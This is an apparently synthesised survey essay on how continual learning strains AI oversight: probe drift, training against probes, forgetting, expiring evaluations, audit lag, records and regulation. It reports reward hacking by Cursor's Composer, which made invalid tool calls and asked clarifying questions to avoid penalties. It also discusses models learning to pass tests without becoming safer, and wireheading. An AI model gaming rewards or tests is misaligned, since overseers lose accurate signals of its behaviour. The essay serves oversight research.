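Neither version made the model worse at learning new tasks here, but on ten biomedical tasks the score in the first column fell slightly, from 0.667 to 0.635 without stored data and to 0.662 with it. In the table, the version without stored data leads EWC, but the lead is within the variation between runs. However, EWC has a harder trade-off, since making its penalty 100 times as strong kept 99.1 percent of what the model had learned but lowered the score right after learning to 0.412.

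These scores measure whether the model keeps its skills, not whether an old probe still works. The version with stored activations lets each feature move by one standard deviation before any penalty applies. Suppose a probe reads a single feature whose values follow a bell curve, and its threshold gives false alarms on 1 percent of harmless texts. If every value rose by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate would rise to about 9 percent. An overseer would still need to check the threshold after every update.

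The autoencoder is also a fixed dictionary of the original model's features, so it may have no entry for a concept the model learns later. It can be incomplete even for the original model. The public autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B captured only about 57 percent of the variation in its activations, so Ning and colleagues trained their own, which captured about 90 percent. The penalty may miss changes in whatever the autoencoder doesn't capture.

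### Refitting the probe during training

A developer can also let the features move and keep the probe up to date. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses this approach to reduce harmful and dishonest behavior. The model writes replies, and a probe gives each token's activations $h_t$ a score $z(h_t)$, which is positive if they look harmful. With one probe and T tokens, training minimizes

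$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \max\big(0,\ 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta\right)$$

The first term is zero when every token scores −1 or less. The second term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's. After each training step, the researchers refit the probe on the same labeled texts, using the changed model's activations.

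In the harmfulness experiments, the refitted probes rotated by up to about 90° within 50 training steps. In the two-activation example for stale probes, the old probe would do no better than chance after a 90° rotation. Yet new probes fitted to the final models had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, the AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

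When the researchers kept the probe fixed, its loss fell to zero while the model still complied with many harmful requests. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had all shifted in the same direction, past the probe's threshold, but new probes could still tell them apart about as well as before. Harmfulness therefore stayed readable without refitting, at least over 50 steps. Refitting kept the probe's score meaningful, which forced the training to change the model's behavior.

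The training reduced the models' general abilities only slightly, partly because the researchers selected versions that kept at least 95 percent of the original scores. But the models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many replies, especially from Mistral 7B, were garbled. The honesty training had no such effect, and it raised a Qwen3-14B model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

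Refitting works only for properties that the labeled texts cover. The honesty probes were trained on examples in which a model was told to deceive. On a test of lies told under pressure, a new probe had an AUC of only 0.73 for the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

### Training the model to keep chosen content readable

Refitting can't help if the information has gone. Dingeto proposes a method called RECAP, which trains the model to keep chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. It adds small linear classifiers, called heads, that read the activations h at one layer and predict facts y about the text, such as whether a certain word appeared recently. The model and the heads train together on

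$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}\big(h(\theta),\ y\big)$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text and w is the weight of the second. An ordinary probe adapts to the model, but here the model also adapts to the heads. Dingeto tested the result with new probes that had played no part in the training. For Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, the results were:

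| Chosen words | Head loss | Added language-modeling loss | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | plain, w = 1 | +0.047 nats | 1.00 |
| 64 | plain, w = 1 | +0.064 nats | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | balanced, w = 0.1 | +0.010 nats | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | balanced, w = 1 | +0.14 to +0.20 nats | 0.97–0.99 |

An increase of 0.010 nats in prediction loss means the model gives the correct next token about 1 percent less probability on average. This increase is not clearly different from zero, since its 95 percent interval runs from −0.015 to +0.034. For 512 words, the model gives the correct token 13 to 18 percent less probability, which is a serious drop.

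The balanced loss gives the rare cases where a word is present as much influence as the common cases where it is absent. With 512 words and the plain loss, the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and new probes could read no more than before. A developer who looked only at the heads' training loss would have thought the method had worked.

The protection also wears off quickly in ordinary fine-tuning without the heads. Developers can keep the heads throughout training (+0.010 nats) or bring them back at intervals, which takes about a tenth of the computing. A system like Composer would need one of these methods in its regular updates.

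A model may not use the content that a probe can read from it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen words, the model's behavior barely changed. A model could also do the relevant computation somewhere the probe doesn't read. The content was also hard to put into words. Dingeto trained a second model to describe the activations, and 44 to 46 percent of the words it named were in the text, up from 6 percent without RECAP. By comparison, about 80 percent of the words named by a probe were correct when it found the same share of the words in the text.

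The probe was useful for checking such descriptions. Dingeto edited them to include false words that an automatic check of the description would miss. With RECAP, the probe distinguished true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without it. But the training protected only the content Dingeto had picked in advance. For other words, the AUC was 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it.

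This is a serious limitation for a model that keeps learning, because its developers have to choose what to keep readable before they know what it will learn. They can reasonably include harmfulness and dishonesty, but they are unlikely to include a password from one user's chat or a habit of praising Anthropic's researchers. Similarly, the feature penalty can protect only what its dictionary contains, and refitting needs labels for the property in question. In-cell learning requires no such choice, but it doesn't keep any particular content readable.

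Protecting some content might make the rest harder to read. In the feature-reader model, adding probes made old features overlap and fade more. Dingeto saw no sign of this in Pythia, where words never chosen for protection stayed about as readable as in the untreated model in all eight runs. But those runs were short compared with months of continual learning. Protecting everything is not an option either, since protecting 512 words had serious drawbacks in a layer with only 768 activations.

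## Evidence from long sequences of updates and from systems in use

A model cannot report what it learned last month if later updates have overwritten it. Experiments that train a model once can't measure how often this happens. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues measured it by teaching Qwen3 models twenty invented facts, one after another (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026).

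### Twenty facts in a row

The researchers trained a model on one fact at a time, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights, so training on the next fact started from the changed model. After the twentieth fact, they asked new questions about the first nineteen. Some questions asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to use it, for example to infer that a Zorvathine vessel could not hold liquid nitrogen because the cold would melt it.

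They compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B. One was distillation, in which a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt acts as a teacher. Training moves the student, which does not see the fact, toward the teacher's next-word probabilities.

| How they trained each fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| one statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases and answered questions | 46% |
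| distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| distillation on the student's own answers | 27% or 31%, depending on the loss |

With a second set of facts, the first two figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

How well the model retained a fact depended mostly on how the researchers taught it the facts that came after. In a separate experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten more, and chose the training for the first fact independently of the training for the other ten.

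| Training for the early fact | Score if later facts used repeated statements | Score if later facts used varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the early fact with varied examples did not protect it. A check right after an update can't show how long the model will be able to report what it learned, because that depends on later training.

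The cause is uncertain. Training on repeated statements changed the weights more than training on varied examples did, so varied examples may have helped partly by making smaller updates. Overlap between the adapters doesn't seem to explain much. When O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushed successive adapters into more separate directions, the model scored 46.7 percent on questions that required using a fact, compared with 44.4 percent without it.

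Forgetting may be milder in larger systems. In the lecture slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) argues that forgetting has become less of an issue because large models have more capacity and developers can use LoRA and replay old data. O'Neill and colleagues used small models and trained each update on one fact alone, but they did use LoRA. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on 100 unrelated tasks fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent over the twenty facts.

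### Facts that leave a trace but no answer

In 54 cases (each one fact in one training run), a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. O'Neill and colleagues then checked how probable the model found a standard statement s of that fact. If $p_0$ is its probability in the original model, $p_i$ its probability right after the model learned it, and $p_{20}$ its probability at the end, then the share of the increase that remains is

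$$r = \frac{\log p_{20}(s) - \log p_0(s)}{\log p_i(s) - \log p_0(s)}$$

The median was 0.69. At that value, if learning a fact made its statement 1,000 times as probable, the statement would still be about 117 times as probable at the end, although the model could no longer answer any question about it.

Of the model's 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained content from a fact it had learned later. A model asked what it learned from an earlier update might likewise describe a later one, which would be more misleading than answering "I don't know". O'Neill and colleagues did not test this, because they asked only about the facts themselves.

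An overseer who has the original statement can score it to find the trace, but has to know what to look for. This was largely true of Chen and colleagues' weight reader too. The trace also doesn't prove that the fact can be recovered. O'Neill and colleagues scored one statement per fact and did not try to decode the answers from the activations. Some of the remaining increase might come from the statements' shared style, and scoring similar statements that the model never learned would help to check this.

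### Telling recent knowledge from old

To report what it learned recently, a model also needs some sign of when it learned each thing. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found one in a model's activations. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random strings, then trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about these people in six stages, each covering different people. When they asked the model about people from all the stages, the average activations for the six stages lined up in the order of training. A probe distinguished first-stage names from sixth-stage names with over 90 percent accuracy, including names not used to fit it. They also trained the model itself to name the stage, and it was right about 80 percent of the time on names left out of that training.

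Training can leave a trace of the order in which it happened, and a model can learn to report that order, but the trace doesn't reliably show when the model first learned something. Repeating an early stage at the end moved its names to the "most recent" position. Training on one stage for 15 passes instead of 5 also made its names look more recent, and the researchers expect that a large enough difference would reverse the order. A fact trained on heavily in June could therefore look newer than one trained on briefly in July.

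The trace also fades. After 30 more passes over mixed data from all six stages, new probes distinguished the first stage from the sixth with only about 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. In all these tests, someone supplied the name, but an overseer who asks "What did you learn last night?" wants the model to come up with the recent items itself.

### Why test results expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will refuse less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the model.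 The assistant's own statement at release that it refuses to write malware would be out of date too.

Testing more often helps only up to a point. Both the Oxford post and Chan warn that if a model learns from its interactions, the tests can become part of its training, and the model may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testing after every update would be ideal but consider it infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. They propose running the system through long simulated histories in a sandbox before release. Evaluators would pause learning at intervals to measure the system's capabilities and propensities. They would then use these records to train a monitor that forecasts how a system's behavior will change, given its current state and upcoming inputs. The pauses would also be a good time to ask the system what has changed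 and compare its answer with the measurements.

One possible obstacle to prediction is chaos, in which small differences grow with every update. If an error in measuring some behavior doubled with each update, an error of 0.1 percentage points would grow to 12.8 points after seven updates, and a model that updates hourly would be unpredictable within a working day.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states. Under the rule −20 + 1.4b, from the example of a model trained on its own record, a model that starts at 51 percent ends at 100, and one that starts at 49 ends at 0. If every sandbox run started above 50, evaluators would never see a model end at 0. No number of good runs can therefore rule out a bad end state, although a single bad run proves that one exists. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend update rules that shrink the differences between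 starting points, as a feedback strength of 0.4 does in the same example, and circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable.

In the Oxford post, Fazl Barez proposes limits on how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, logs of what it learned, continuous certification, and separate components for safety behavior and new learning. He also suggests checking whether the internal features behind refusals have survived recent updates, but concedes that mature methods for this don't exist. Barez also worked on the trajectory paper, so the two sources are not independent. A drift limit requires a good measure of distance, and Shire and Kim's results with probes suggest that the size of an update is not a good measure.

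Chan suggests lightweight checks that can run constantly, such as probes and metamorphic tests. A metamorphic test compares answers that ought to agree, so it works even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. Evaluators could apply this to self-reports by asking a model whether it has become curt and, separately, whether its replies have become friendlier. If it says yes to both, at least one answer is probably wrong. Consistent answers could still both be wrong, and Chan doubts that these checks would be sufficient.

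### When safety training is no longer the last change

Developers usually give a model its safety training near the end, and nothing a frozen model meets in use can undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it. Once a model learns in use, its most recent training comes from its users and tasks, which nobody selected with safety in mind. Tests before release become less informative. Removing dangerous material from the original training data also protects less, because the model can learn the same material later. The argument builds on an earlier post by Samuel Knoche, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*

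The risks are much smaller if learning stays within fixed bounds or takes the form of text that people can read. In the fact-stream study, better training on an early fact did not protect it from later updates. Safety training is much broader than a single fact and may be more durable, but if stronger initial training also failed to protect it, developers would have to control the later updates.

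Developers could again make the final update before each release by adding some safety training, which the LessWrong post suggests doing daily. This would work for a model like Composer, whose updates all pass through Cursor, but not for one that changes with every conversation.

The comments on the post do not rebut the argument. One commenter pointed out that it leaves out wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. According to the reply, continual learning does make this more likely, but it can also happen in ordinary training. The commenter was more hopeful about letting an overseer learn alongside the system it watches. That would keep the overseer's checks up to date, but someone would have to check the changing overseer too. The commenter also suggested that what a system chooses to remember could reveal its values. This seems more useful for written memories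 than for weights, because the training method largely determines what the weights retain.

According to the post, a system with a detailed memory of its past actions could also explain them better, provided it is honest. But remembering what it did on a given day would not show the system what that day's update changed.

### What companies have measured

Cursor has published measurements for two models that it updates from live use. One is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that deploying a checkpoint and collecting data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. For Composer, the other model, Jackson and colleagues report that its edits stayed in users' code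 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

These figures describe how well the products work, but Cursor's posts contain no measurements of whether either model can describe its updates, how long probes stay accurate, or what the models forget. No other company appears to have published such measurements for a deployed system that changes its weights, and few such systems exist. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, many enterprises can supply records of past use but have no live learning loop yet.

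Composer provides two real examples of unwanted learning. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Counting edits can therefore reveal an important change without access to the weights, but only if someone is already tracking the relevant measure.

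### How old an audit is when it arrives

Suppose an audit takes two days and the model updates every hour. When the auditors deliver their report, the checkpoint they saved and tested is 48 updates behind the current model. This lag is the length of the audit divided by the time between updates.

| System | Time between updates | Age of a two-day audit on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | 5 hours | 9 or 10 updates |
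| Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 24 to 32 updates |
| the example | 1 hour | 48 updates |
| a company model in one of Chan's scenarios | 1 minute | 2,880 updates |

If the auditors start their next audit only when this one ends, this report remains the newest for two more days, by which time it is 96 updates old. More auditors could cover every checkpoint by starting an audit every hour and running 48 at once, but each report would still arrive 48 updates late. To reduce the delay, the developer has to shorten the audit or hold back each update until it passes.

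An old report can still be accurate. If each of 48 updates moves a behavior by 0.1 percentage points in the same direction, a report that was correct beforehand will be off by 4.8 points. If the movements are random, they partly cancel out, and the typical error is 0.1 × √48, or about 0.7 points. Steady drift is therefore a greater danger than random movement, as it was for models trained on records of their own behavior.

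Personal copies multiply the work. To audit every version of N copies, the number of audits running at any time is

$$N \times \frac{T}{u}$$

In Chan's scenario, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates each minute, which would require 500 × 2,880 = 1.44 million audits at once. In another scenario, half of all adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning. If 3 billion assistants each updated once a day, they would require 6 billion audits at once.

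Auditors could test a random sample instead. If one copy in 1,000 has developed a dangerous habit, a sample of about 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such copy, whether there are a million copies or a billion. This could show that the problem exists, but not which untested copies have it, so people who want to know about their own assistant may not get an answer.

### Records kept outside the model

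Overseers don't have to rely on the model's memory of its updates. They can keep records.

| Record | What it can establish exactly | What still needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| saved checkpoints | which weights answered a user, and how two versions differ | what the difference does |
| log of training data | what the model trained on, and when | what it learned, and whether it still knows it |
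| update history, with settings and random seeds | how developers made each update | which examples caused a behavior |
| test results for each version | how that version did on those tests | behavior that nobody tested |

With these records, an overseer can answer some questions much better than a model could. Suppose the overseer finds a bad habit in today's model that was absent a year ago. With hourly checkpoints, there are 8,760 updates to search. The overseer can test the checkpoint in the middle, keep the half in which the habit appeared, and repeat. After at most 14 tests, the overseer will have found an update that introduced the habit. If the habit came and went, this may not be the first update that introduced it, and an unreliable test could lead the overseer to keep the wrong half. The overseer can then look up what the model trained on in that hour in the data log, but still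 has to work out which part mattered.

A log of training data doesn't reliably show what a model now knows. Two models could have logs that list the same twenty facts in the same order, yet one might correctly answer 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts and the other 46 percent. A log can also omit things the model learned. For example, Composer learned to make broken tool calls because of a gap in the reward rules, and no training example had to describe that behavior.

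Saving every version of a 30-gigabyte model that updates hourly produces 720 gigabytes of checkpoints a day, or 72 million gigabytes a day for 100,000 personal copies. If each update is a 0.1-gigabyte adapter, developers can save only the adapters, which take up 1/300 of the space. Developers can restore an earlier version, but that removes everything the model has learned since, good or bad. Removing one harmful lesson is much harder than deleting a document from a memory store, as the Oxford post points out.

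Some companies already keep the old version of a model running for comparison. Baseten, which hosts models for the retraining startup Trajectory, treats each new checkpoint as an experiment and the previous one as its control. It divides live traffic between them and promotes the new one only if the data support it. This comparison shows how the latest update affects whatever the company measures, and few self-reports could be as accurate. But only people who can see such records benefit from them, and Search Engine Journal notes that if Google released its sleep method, nobody outside the company would see the updates.

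### When an updated model counts as a new one

Parts of the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to certain models, identified partly by the computing power used to train them, which is a stand-in for capability (Wilf-Townsend, 2025, *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, in Lawfare). If a model can gain abilities through use, its training before release becomes a less reliable guide to whether it needs regulation. If each user's copy also learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users.

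Wilf-Townsend does not propose a point at which an updated model becomes a new one, and according to the Oxford post, there is no natural boundary, whether after one million interactions or ten million. If every change to the weights creates a new model, Composer could become about 34 new models a week. But a model could change greatly without triggering a review if only a new product name counts. A rule based on measured changes in behavior seems more sensible, but it would miss any change that the tests don't cover.

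Regulators could instead control how developers let their models change, or examine individual copies. Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to create pressure for both, and warns that monitoring individual copies could threaten users' privacy.

Liability is also harder to assign. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and another company adapts it for insurance. An insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate by how they use it. The agent may have had no way to notice the change, and the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls the model. Saved checkpoints and data logs could show when the discrimination began and whose data came before it, but a court would still have to decide which of the three should have prevented it.
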